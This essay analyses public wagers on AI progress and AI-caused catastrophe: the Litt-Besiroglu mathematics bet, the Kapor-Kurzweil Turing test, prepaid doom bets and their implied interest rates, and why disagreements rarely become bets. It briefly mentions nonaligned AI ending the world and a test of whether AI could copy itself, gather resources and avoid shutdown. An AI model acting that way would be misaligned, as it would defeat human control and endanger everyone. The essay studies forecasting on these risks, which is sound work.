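Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt's description of his bet with Besiroglu. Besiroglu wins if, by 2030, AI tools can autonomously produce papers that Litt considers comparable to the best few papers of 2025, at a cost similar to that of human experts. Litt gave him 3 to 1 odds, which favour Besiroglu if his chance of winning is above 25%.

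Besiroglu (2025) gives a slightly different account in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The papers must be in number theory and as good as those published in 2025 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. The AI may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper and must not receive detailed mathematical guidance. The deadline is March 2030, and Litt decides who won.

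The *Annals* publishes dozens of papers a year, so an AI could match a typical one without matching the best few. Since Litt is the judge, his understanding of the standard will probably matter more than either written version of it.

In February 2026 Litt said, "I now expect to lose this bet". The original odds made sense for him only if he gave Besiroglu less than a 25% chance of winning. If he now thought Besiroglu had a better than even chance, his estimate of Besiroglu's odds had more than tripled in less than a year, from below 1:3 to above 1:1.

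Part of the evidence at the time came from First Proof, a test in which mathematicians took ten lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones) from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. An OpenAI model appeared to prove five and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt said the performance was better than he had expected. But writing a paper takes much more than proving a lemma someone else has stated, because it also requires finding a question worth answering. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt argued that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged", or very uneven, for a long time.

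Litt has to judge more than the quality of the mathematics. If mathematicians had guided the AI towards an outstanding paper, he would also have to decide how much human help was too much and what the computing had cost.

A rule based on publication would avoid relying on Litt's personal judgement, but leading journals can take more than a year to review a paper, so a good enough result might miss the deadline. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a related difficulty with a forecast that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecast seemed to have clearly failed after AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, but on closer inspection the answer was more ambiguous.

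Like Caplan, Litt loses money if he rules for the AI. Other mathematicians can read the same papers and object if he dismisses a great one, which helps protect him from suspicion. He has also announced that he expects to lose, which would make a stubborn ruling against Besiroglu more embarrassing. Neither safeguard would help much with a borderline paper, because good mathematicians might sincerely disagree about it.

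### Twenty-four hours of conversation

Kapor and Kurzweil tried to remove this dependence on one person's opinion by writing a long procedure. Kapor founded the software company Lotus, and Kurzweil is an inventor known for his AI forecasts. In *Bet 1* (2002), they put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor is right that none will, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he is wrong.

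In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that judges exchange written messages with people and a computer and try to tell them apart. He left many details open, including how long they should talk and how expert the judges should be. The rules in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, fill these in:

1. Kapor and Kurzweil, or their representatives, take two seats on a committee and choose someone with a middle-ground view for the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, chooses.
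2. The committee appoints three judges and three human contestants whom the judges don't know.
3. Each judge chats with each person and the computer for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in total. All four candidates may invent stories about themselves.
4. Each judge decides which candidates are human, then ranks them from 1 for the least human to 4 for the most human.

The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges. Its median rank must also be at least as high as the median rank of two of the three people.

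Even a perfect imitation of a person would have a 44% chance of failing this second condition in one trial. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, any candidate, human or computer, would meet it only 9/16 of the time, or about 56%. (It would finish in the top two half the time, and ties add the other 1/16.)

Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't set the number the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, a perfect imitator would have about a 92% chance of passing at least one trial, 59% of passing at least two, and 18% of passing all three. The committee has to write the detailed rules, so the number it chooses could matter as much as the quality of the computer.

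The definition of a human is also outdated. It excludes anyone whose intelligence has been "enhanced" by machine intelligence, even through an external computer. Kapor and Kurzweil presumably wanted to stop contestants from getting help, but a strict reading might exclude people who regularly use chatbots. The rules allow the bettors to correct provisions that turn out to be unfair or impossible to carry out.

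#### Why a five-minute pass is not enough

In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped excuse its mistakes, and convinced a third of the judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil posted his own conversation with the program, found it lacking and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of such dubious announcements.

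More recent results are much stronger. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants talk with a person and an AI for five minutes and then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, participants picked it over the real person 73% of the time.

But Kapor and Kurzweil's judges get two hours with each candidate, 24 times as long. In that time a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game, or check whether an invented life story stays consistent. Jones and Bergen used students and paid online participants, while the committee can choose judges with experience of exposing chatbots. Success in a five-minute test makes a win for Kurzweil more likely, but it doesn't show that a model could pass as human under these conditions.

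A session can take place before 2029 if someone who calls for it also finds the money. Otherwise, the deciding session takes place in 2029. Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus forecasters in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Both men have a say in choosing the judges, so the loser can't easily complain of bias. But the procedure tests imitation, so a computer that can do mathematics better than any person must hide this from the judges, and it could lose by answering too quickly or knowing too much. Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about whether machines would reach human-level intelligence, but the result may mostly depend on whether a developer has trained an AI to pretend convincingly to be human for two hours.

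### The price of a clear criterion

An imperfect judge can still provide better evidence than an exact number. Suppose one person gives an event a 75% chance and another gives it 25%. If the outcome is always reported correctly, a report that the event happened favours the first person by 3 to 1.

Now suppose they appoint a judge who gets the answer wrong 10% of the time, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". The first person should expect a "yes" with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and the second with probability 30%. A "yes" then favours the first person by about 2.3 to 1. If they instead use a published figure that anyone can read but that gives the wrong answer about the underlying event 30% of the time, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, and a "yes" favours the first person by only 1.5 to 1.

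This calculation assumes that both people accept the judge's error rate. If the loser thinks the judge was biased, the ruling may persuade nobody. Ellen can hardly dispute Anthropic's published revenue, so that figure is more useful for settling who pays, even when the judge's ruling would be better evidence of who was right.

Caplan accepted this trade openly in a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether the change will be good or bad. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half that level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

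Caplan and Karnofsky agreed that Caplan would decide whether either condition was plausibly met "conceptually, as opposed to officially", rather than rely on official statistics for world output. Karnofsky worried that AI systems might produce enormous quantities of goods in space for their own purposes and that no government would count them. Caplan acknowledged that the arrangement made him "the judge in my own case" and said he was humbled by the trust.

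The wide gap between the two thresholds makes that trust less risky. Output would have to grow by more than 7% a year for twenty years to quadruple, so in most cases Caplan could misjudge it considerably without changing the result. Alexander and Vitor's bet had no such margin in 2022, when Alexander could claim a third scene only if a globe near a llama's tail counted as a bell and a robot in a small hat counted as a farmer.

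## Bets on whether AI will end the world

Karnofsky can win his bet with Caplan if AI halves the world economy, because somebody would probably still be around to pay him. A person who expects AI to kill everyone can't count on being paid. Suppose Ann gives extinction by 2030 a 60% chance and bets Ben $100 on it at even odds, payable afterwards. She can't collect if she is right and owes $100 if she is wrong, so her expected loss is $40. A bigger prize wouldn't help, because she could never spend it. Yudkowsky faced the same problem with the proposed bet on economic growth.

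A pessimist who bets that AI will end the world could not collect after winning, so the optimist pays first. The pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. If the pessimist is right, they will have had the use of the money in the meantime.

### A hundred dollars in 2017 for two hundred in 2030

Caplan and Yudkowsky made the best-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" (roughly, AI that pursues its own goals outside human control) has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms:

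- Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth".
- He also wins if a person who controls an AI deliberately uses it to end the world in a particular way. He does not win if someone builds an AI and simply turns it loose.
- In unclear cases, a third party acceptable to both decides, mainly by asking what has become of the resources humanity could have used in space.
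- If everyone still seems to be alive, nobody can escape payment by arguing that the world is a simulation.

Some of these clauses could matter only after everyone was dead. Caplan said he would have bet at the same odds on the world ending for any reason, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He said he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world. He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance."

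### How much fear it takes to accept

Suppose the optimist pays X now and is to receive kX after T years if the world survives. The pessimist gives catastrophe a probability d, and r is the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he weighs money now against money later. To him, X today is worth X(1 + r)^T at the deadline, and he expects to repay kX with probability 1 − d. He therefore gains on average when

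(1 − d)k < (1 + r)^T.

In Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, the repayment multiple k was 2 and the term T was about 13 years. At an interest rate of 2%, (1.02)^13 is about 1.29, so Yudkowsky could expect to gain if he put the chance of catastrophe above 35%. At 5.5%, money doubles in 13 years, so he could have expected to break even while believing there was no chance of catastrophe. Caplan wrote that in his mind the bet was primarily about whether real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

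The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody will have to repay a mortgage either if the world ends. His question exposes a limit of the formula, which compares taking the money with not taking it. Someone who can borrow elsewhere should compare the bet with a loan:

- On the bet, he expects to repay (1 − d)k for each dollar he receives.
- On a loan at rate r, he expects to repay (1 − d)(1 + r)^T.

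The factor 1 − d appears in both and cancels, so the bet is cheaper only if k is less than (1 + r)^T, whether he gives catastrophe a 1% chance or a 99% chance. For anyone who could borrow for 13 years at about 5.5% after inflation, Yudkowsky's bet was equivalent to an ordinary loan, and accepting it gave almost no evidence about d.

Some economists have tried to infer investors' beliefs about AI from market interest rates. They argue that people who expect either extinction or enormous wealth have less reason to save, so real rates should rise well before AI transforms the world. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would happen, because the supply of loans and the demand for them might both collapse if everyone expected the world to end. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most labour and growth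 rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. If he is right, low rates don't show that investors think transformative AI is far away.

### Ten thousand euros on the end of 2027

Vasco Grilo, a donor in the effective altruism movement, had given most of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety before he became sceptical of that work and decided animal welfare was a better cause. He proposed a bet to Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was zero to five years away and would bring a roughly 90% chance of doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

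In June 2024, Grilo and Greg Colbourn announced the terms of a bet on whether AI will end the world (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024.

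The condition for repayment doesn't mention AI. An accident that killed Colbourn and all his heirs would cancel the debt, but an AI catastrophe that killed billions of people and spared one heir would not.

Grilo counted the bet as lasting 3.67 years. Doubling money in that time takes growth of about 21% a year after inflation, so this loan was much more expensive than Yudkowsky's. The table shows the lowest probability each man had to assign to catastrophe to expect a gain from taking the money.

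| Yearly interest rate after inflation | Yudkowsky, 13 years | Colbourn, 3.67 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 50% | above 50% |
| 2% | above 35% | above 46% |
| 5.5% | any probability | above 39% |
| 10% | any probability | above 29% |
| 21% | any probability | any probability |

Colbourn's acceptance is therefore better evidence of real fear, because few people with good credit would pay 21%. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay. His expected repayment was half of €20,000, or €10,000, so he expected to break even, ignoring interest.

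In 2026 Colbourn made a second bet, this time with Caplan. According to *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Colbourn received $250 and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. Because the term is less than four years, the implied interest rate is above 19%. Caplan called the bet a much better deal for him than his 2017 bet. He thought pessimists should also like their side better than in 2017, because AI had developed faster than most people expected. Nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him in between.

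### Why not borrow from a bank?

Caplan also wrote that he had never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers obviously would if they took their view seriously.

Zach Stein-Perlman made a related criticism of Colbourn's bet with Grilo in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He argued that Colbourn could make the same donation by borrowing 10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about 15,000 in four years, which is about 11% interest a year before inflation.

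Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan. He had assets but no stable income, and had failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose the collateral. Grilo thought cheaper loans were no reason to refuse a profitable bet. In his view, a pessimist should borrow from banks until the next loan is no better than the bet, then take the bet as well.

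A few people have made financial decisions based on their fears, with nobody betting against them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI around 2027, told Grilo that this was why his family had not paid off its student debt. He said he had also bought a car on credit with the longest repayment period he could get. AI researcher Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement (Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*). If he is wrong, he will be poorer in old age, a larger loss than most bettors risk.

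Caplan's argument works best against someone who is nearly certain of doom and wants to enjoy the time left. But Colbourn once put the probability at "maybe 60%", which left a 40% chance that he would live on with whatever debts he had run up. He also wanted the money for a campaign to prevent the catastrophe.

### Will the pessimist pay?

Grilo put the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year, or less than one in two million over the whole bet. He expected to receive only 90% of the potential benefit, so almost all of his doubt must have been about something other than extinction, mainly whether Colbourn would pay in full.

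Shares had returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 by the deadline. He therefore needed only a 60% chance of being paid the €20,000 to match the expected return on shares. At the same rate, $100 grows to $189 in 13 years, so Caplan's first bet required a 94% chance of repayment. One commenter in 2017 thought that whether both men would remember the bet and bother to settle it mattered more than whether the world would end.

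The risk of default also depends on the belief being bet on. Colbourn said in the comments that only an "immoral sociopath" would ignore the disgrace of not paying. Another reader countered that someone who expected the world to end within four years, and thought money might prevent it, should spend everything and worry about reputation in the unlikely event of survival. Nobody could then sensibly trust that person to repay. Colbourn answered that burning shared resources for short-term gain had created the danger from AI to begin with.

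Grilo expected the danger to look much the same in late 2027 as when they made the bet, so he saw no reason for Colbourn to become more desperate. But if Colbourn is right about AI, the danger may look far worse by then, and he will have more reason to spend the €20,000 on preventing it.

Collateral would protect the optimist, but it would defeat the pessimist's purpose. If Colbourn had locked up €20,000 to secure the bet, PauseAI would have received €10,000, but he would have had €20,000 less to spend before the deadline. Giving PauseAI €10,000 of his own money and making no bet would have left him with €10,000 more to spend. Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, since he thought there was about a 50% chance he would need it.

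He was willing to bet up to $250,000 and could have sold a rental house to pay, but he had heard that a contract secured on the house probably wouldn't be enforceable. He preferred to rely on his public reputation. But one sceptic, who put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%, still refused this kind of bet because it meant lending money to a stranger in another country.

### Publicity and the value of later money

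Another reader objected that Colbourn was making a bet that lost money on average and hoping to make up for the loss in publicity, while presenting it as a test of beliefs. If people accept bad odds to promote a cause, onlookers can't infer probabilities from the odds.

Colbourn denied that he expected to lose, but agreed that publicity was a large part of the point. He wanted to show that he was serious and to persuade even one more person to worry about AI. By July 2026, more than fifty later forum posts and comments had linked to the bet. He also thought €10,000 would do much more for PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028. Both motives gave him reason to accept even if he put the probability of doom well under 40%, so his acceptance is weaker evidence of his probability than the interest rate suggests.

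Colbourn had also hoped to bet against someone who favoured racing ahead with AI, but Grilo was a fellow effective altruist. Several others in the movement offered to take Grilo's side, one of them for a six-figure sum. Colbourn could probably have got better terms, since so many optimists were willing to bet and there were so few pessimists.

Adjusting the repayment for inflation keeps its purchasing power constant, but people may still care less about money after AI has transformed the economy. Colbourn hoped that his investments would more than double if the world survived, making repayment easy. One commenter pointed out that someone who accepts a bet for this reason is really betting on high investment returns.

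### Grilo's offers to people with short timelines

Grilo kept looking for opponents, offering to bet up to $10,000. In one version, he would pay $10,000 if superintelligent AI arrived by the end of 2028, based on how a Metaculus question resolved, and would receive $10,000 if it didn't. He said he had messaged some prominent people who worried about AI, without success.

This version brought back the original problem that a pessimist might not live to collect. Grilo suggested a later deadline to compensate. Someone who thought they had a 60% chance of winning, and an 80% chance of being paid if they won, would expect to gain 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.08 of the stake, or $800 on a $10,000 bet. He accepted that no deadline would suit someone pessimistic enough about getting paid.

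Kokotajlo turned down a prepaid bet in January 2025. He asked why he should take $10,000 now and owe $20,000 in 2028 when he could get an ordinary loan at low interest. Grilo worked out how long he could afford to wait for repayment and conceded that Kokotajlo would be better off with a loan. Kokotajlo had already made several such bets, worth about $1,000 in total. He said making them "wasn't rational" and that he had done it to prove he was serious.

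Another reader said he might start to consider the prepaid offer if he had to repay $15,000 instead of $20,000. A third proposed instead to take $50,000 from Grilo and repay $75,000 if AI couldn't do a typical senior software engineer's job by 2031. The sum was too large for Grilo. He also agreed that AI would largely automate software engineering by then, but he doubted that this would cause explosive economic growth.

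In May 2025, the superforecaster David Manheim accepted a bet about jobs rather than human survival. Grilo staked $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that US unemployment would be below 8% in 2027. Manheim said his view came partly from short AI timelines and partly from pessimism about US economic policy, so he could win because of an ordinary recession.

Grilo suspected that most people refused his bet because they didn't really believe in short timelines. Some may not have, but the refusals are poor evidence of this, because a pessimist who can borrow cheaply should turn down Grilo's prepaid terms however much they fear AI.

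### If everyone is still alive

Neither deadline has arrived. Colbourn gave about a 50% chance that he would be alive at the end of 2027, and Grilo gave almost 100%. If Colbourn is alive then, the result will favour Grilo by about 2 to 1, or one bit, as much as Yudkowsky gained from the olympiad gold. Against someone who had given catastrophe a 15% chance, it would favour Grilo by less than 1.2 to 1. Nobody will ever settle one of these bets in the pessimist's favour, so an optimist's unbroken record of wins means little unless the losers had given catastrophe a high probability.

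Survival could also have two different explanations. Colbourn's 50% combined a forecast of when AGI would arrive with a 90% chance that it would be fatal, which implies about a 56% chance that it would arrive in time. If AGI doesn't arrive in time, he was wrong about the date, and his 90% remains untested. If it does arrive and everyone lives, he gave that outcome only a 10% chance, and it favours the view that AGI is safe over his by about 10 to 1.

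A commenter on the 2017 post described an older bet that comes closer to testing the danger itself. In 2008 he paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and it does not destroy the world. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit if he thinks the chance of that is below 1%, and he owes nothing if AI is simply late. But if a superintelligence appears and leaves everyone alive, they will have to agree that it was nonaligned, and Yudkowsky could cite everyone's survival as evidence that it was aligned.

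## Why so few disputes become bets

Yudkowsky and Christiano dropped at least eight proposals and kept only the one about the olympiad. Other bettors agreed on terms more easily, but their bets often tested something narrower than the claim that started the argument. The table compares eight wagers as they stood in early December 2026.

| Dispute | What they bet on | Probabilities | Who or what decides | Bearing on the dispute |
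|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano: will AI's decisive jump come suddenly? | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% and 8% | Contest scores, confirmed by Christiano | Slightly favours Yudkowsky as a forecaster, almost nothing about takeoff |
| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu: is dangerous AI a few years away? | Two of seven milestones by 2026 | Either side of 50% | Published results | Sceptics underestimated progress on exams; the danger is still in dispute |
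| Alexander and Vitor: will better models learn to combine the parts of a scene? | Three of five pictures by June 2025 | Either side of 50% | The bettors, then Gwern | Strong evidence of improvement, little about why earlier models failed |
| Barnett and Caplan: will AI live up to its hype? | As on five of six exams by 2029 | Either side of 50% | Caplan | Open, but two As have already changed Caplan's mind |
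| Ellen and Abramovitch: will the AI market crash by 2029? | Revenues up to the end of 2026 | 25% and 4% | Company figures | Almost certainly no collapse in revenue; a later crash is still possible |
| Brundage and Marcus: how close is AI to general intelligence? | Eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Either side of 91% | A panel | Open |
| Besiroglu and Litt: can AI do first-rate mathematics? | Outstanding papers by 2030 | Either side of 25% | Litt | Open, though Litt expects to lose |
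| Colbourn and Grilo: will AI soon kill everyone? | Colbourn and all his heirs being dead at the end of 2027 | About 50% and almost 0% | Whether anyone is left to pay | Open, and only Grilo can collect |

Both people stated a probability in only three of the eight pairs. For the other five, the odds show at most that one person's probability was above the figure the odds implied and the other's was below it, assuming each expected to gain. Most of these bettors belong to a few overlapping online communities where betting is admired, so the cases probably make turning a disagreement into a bet look easier than it is.

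Six obstacles recur in these wagers and in the proposals that people dropped. The strongest evidence is for the obstacle that people who disagree about AI's long-term outcome often make similar predictions for the next few years.

### The same forecast until the last year

Suppose two theories cover the next ten years. For each of the first nine, both give a 90% chance that AI improves and the economy grows normally. For the tenth year, one theory gives an economic boom a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%.

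Both theories imply the same probabilities for the first nine years, so an observer who starts at even odds between them will still be at even odds when those years end, however many bets have been settled. A boom in the tenth year then moves the observer to 9 to 1. Nobody would have placed the earlier bets anyway, because no odds would have led both sides to expect a gain.

Slightly different predictions about the early years would hardly help settle the dispute. If one theory gives each of a series of independent events a 52% chance and the other gives it 50%, it takes nearly 2,900 bets on average to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the first theory, even if that theory is exactly right.

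In a conversation with Cotra, published by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano both thought their views followed from observing the present-day world. Each was therefore disappointed when he asked the other for a bold prediction about it. Yudkowsky thought betting would be easier if they couldn't look at graphs and, for example, had to use their theories to estimate a quantity's later values from those for 2010 and 2011. But they would also have had to know very little about the field, which was hard after following it for years.

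With the olympiad, they partly avoided the problem, because theorem-proving had almost no trend that both could extend. Alexander and Vitor avoided it more fully because they disagreed about a fault that image generators already had, and their explanations led to different forecasts for the next three years.

### Results that come too late

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether world output would grow by 10% in any year before AI ended the world. Yudkowsky thought it would not, so he could have won a bet on this only once the world had ended.

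Christiano's theory would also take time to test. Its strongest claims were about industries where the profits at stake are larger than the research budgets. In 2021 he thought AI had not reached that stage, because none of the leading laboratories was close to paying for itself. Yudkowsky called it "a bit of a shame" that the theory couldn't be falsified yet, since he thought the world might end before most laboratories had paid for themselves.

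Barnett and Besiroglu avoided a long wait by choosing milestones they considered well short of AGI, and Barnett saw within a year that he was likely to lose. His later bet with Caplan runs until 2029, but anyone could give a new model one of Caplan's exams, and a model got the first A after about three months. A test that people can easily repeat can provide evidence long before the bet is settled.

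### A wide view against a narrow one

Yudkowsky's offer to bet on "literally anything else" but Christiano's forecast for Codex reflected a real difference between them. Yudkowsky expected more surprises than Christiano did, but he didn't know what they would be.

Christiano later asked whether this meant that Yudkowsky expected more innovations as big as the Transformer, even in mature fields. Yudkowsky answered that these were "much more permitted" on his view than on Christiano's, but that he couldn't predict how people would direct their efforts as the field grew. To bet against him, Christiano needed Yudkowsky's probability for such innovations, and "permitted" could mean 5% or 50%.

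Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to make a bold prediction that no ordinary superforecaster would. Christiano had trouble finding one because he didn't consider his view narrow or strange.

Under the terms of his bet, Tomás B. won if any two of seven milestones were reached, so he didn't need to know where the surprises would come. Cotra's proposed basket of benchmarks would also have let Yudkowsky bet without knowing this.

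### Events that drift away from the question

Ellen wanted to bet on a crash but instead bet on revenues, which could hold up even if investors lost their money. Such a substitution usually makes a bet less informative without preventing it, but people who expect the substitution have less reason to bet.

In September 2021, Christiano predicted that the measures people were already tracking wouldn't jump, and that Yudkowsky would instead point to some new application. Christiano expected to reply that the application wasn't very valuable, while Yudkowsky would see it as a small version of a world-ending AI appearing from nowhere.

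Christiano gave the Go program AlphaGo Zero as an example of an argument that could go on indefinitely. He would say that the program wasn't really above the trend if you extended the trend backwards. Yudkowsky would object that nobody had been measuring that trend, so Christiano couldn't make it up in retrospect. Christiano would answer that nobody had measured it because programs of its kind had been worse than traditional ones until about two years earlier.

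Litt and Besiroglu's bet mostly avoids drifting from their original disagreement, which was about whether AI would write first-rate mathematics papers. They bet on whether that would happen, so they have to rely on Litt's judgement of what counts as first-rate.

### Terms that take work to write

Even a bet on one published number can take a lot of drafting. The terms of one wager on US economic growth specify the exact government data series. They measure growth from the previous peak, so that recovery from a recession doesn't count, and define population as human beings only, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

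Even professionals can misinterpret forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It asked panel members what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid". According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the published report treated their answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25%.

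Christiano was partly responsible for the olympiad bet's unclear deadline. He acknowledged on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that both he and Yudkowsky had mentioned the end of 2025 early on.

Caplan and Barnett avoided most of the drafting by using exams and a marking scale that already existed. Yudkowsky's main worry was that he and Christiano would make the same forecasts. Drafting probably wasn't what stopped them, since Cotra said they could probably get someone else to do the legwork if that were the only problem with the basket of benchmarks.

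### Small stakes and stakes nobody can collect

Money is the least common reason that disputes fail to become bets. Kokotajlo had no reason to take Grilo's prepaid bet because he could borrow more cheaply, and half a million dollars may have been too little to interest Musk. But Yudkowsky and Christiano made the best-documented bet without staking any money.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their credibility, which a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* converted into play money. If each man starts with 1,000 units, Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky 37. If an AI wins the gold medal, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667, which gives Yudkowsky twice as much credibility. He can use that credibility immediately, whereas a cash bet on the end of the world would pay out too late for him to spend the money.

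Larger stakes may make people more careful. In the comments on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Abramovitch said small bets were a cheap way of signalling, while larger ones forced people to be a little more serious. Another commenter replied that the size of a bet should be judged relative to a person's income. Ellen's $5,000 may therefore have been a more serious commitment than the same sum from a wealthier person.

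### When someone else's eagerness is a warning

Even a well-designed bet is open to Hanson's worry about the eager stranger, who may know something you don't.

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, showed how far this reasoning can go. In their example, two people have the same initial beliefs but then receive different private information. Call them Ann and Ben. One of five situations holds, and each gives an event a different chance of happening:

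| Situation | Chance that it holds | Chance of the event if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Ben will pay Ann a dollar if the event happens, and she will pay him a dollar if it doesn't. Ann can recognise situation 5, but can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. Ben can recognise situation 1, but can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5.

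Suppose situation 3 holds. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so she gives the event a two-thirds chance. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, so he gives it one third. Both want to bet until they think about each other:

1. In situation 1, Ben would refuse, because he would know that the event was 80% likely. If Ann knew only that it was 1 or 2, Ben's willingness to bet would tell her that it was 2, where she has just a 25% chance of winning. She would therefore refuse in both.
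2. In situation 5, Ann would refuse, because she would know that the event was only 20% likely. If Ben knew only that it was 4 or 5, her willingness would tell him that it was 4, where he has just a 25% chance of winning. He would refuse in both.
3. Ann actually knows that it is 3 or 4. Since Ben would refuse in 4, his willingness means that it is 3. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, and since Ann would refuse in 2, he reaches the same conclusion.

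The event now has a 50% chance for both of them, and neither expects to gain. Anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

The general theorem requires that nobody has any other reason to trade, such as a need for insurance, and that everyone agrees on how to interpret new information. It also requires common knowledge that everyone finds the trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

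The theorem doesn't rule out a bet if Ann and Ben disagreed from the start. Suppose she gave the event a 60% chance and he gave it 30% before either had any private information. Both can expect to gain from a bet on that difference, and Ben's willingness to make one needn't mean he knows something she doesn't, because his lower starting estimate is enough to explain it. Once they have made every such bet, the theorem applies again. New private information then gives them no reason to make another, as long as they would interpret it in the same way.

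*Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris, 1994) examines what happens to no-trade theorems when people start from different beliefs. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that trade then follows the direction of people's disagreements rather than that of their private information.

Yudkowsky and Christiano started from different assumptions about how technology develops and explained their reasoning to each other at length, so the theorem is a poor explanation of why they made so few bets. Yudkowsky did show some of the caution it describes. He was keen to hear where Christiano disagreed with superforecasters, but wouldn't promise to bet against him there, partly because Christiano knew the field.

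### Twenty-two people look for a better question

People with different starting assumptions should be happy to bet if they can find a suitable event. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for one (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, all of them experts in the field. The other eleven, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical.

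They worked on it for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4, so the discussions don't account for all of the group's fall.

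Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Halving the gap would take about 13 equally good, unrelated questions, but the answers to real questions about AI are probably related.

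A disagreement is hard to turn into a bet when the people involved agree about the near future. Suppose Ann gives catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 1%, but both give some test result a 20% chance. They then have no reason to bet against each other on that result.

- If the result occurs, Ann goes to 36% and Ben to 3%, a gap of 33 points.
- If it doesn't, Ann goes to 16% and Ben to 0.5%, a gap of 15.5 points.

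The average gap is 0.2 × 33 + 0.8 × 15.5 = 19 points, the same as before. The average stays the same whenever both people give the result the same probability, unless the result could make Ben the more worried of the two.

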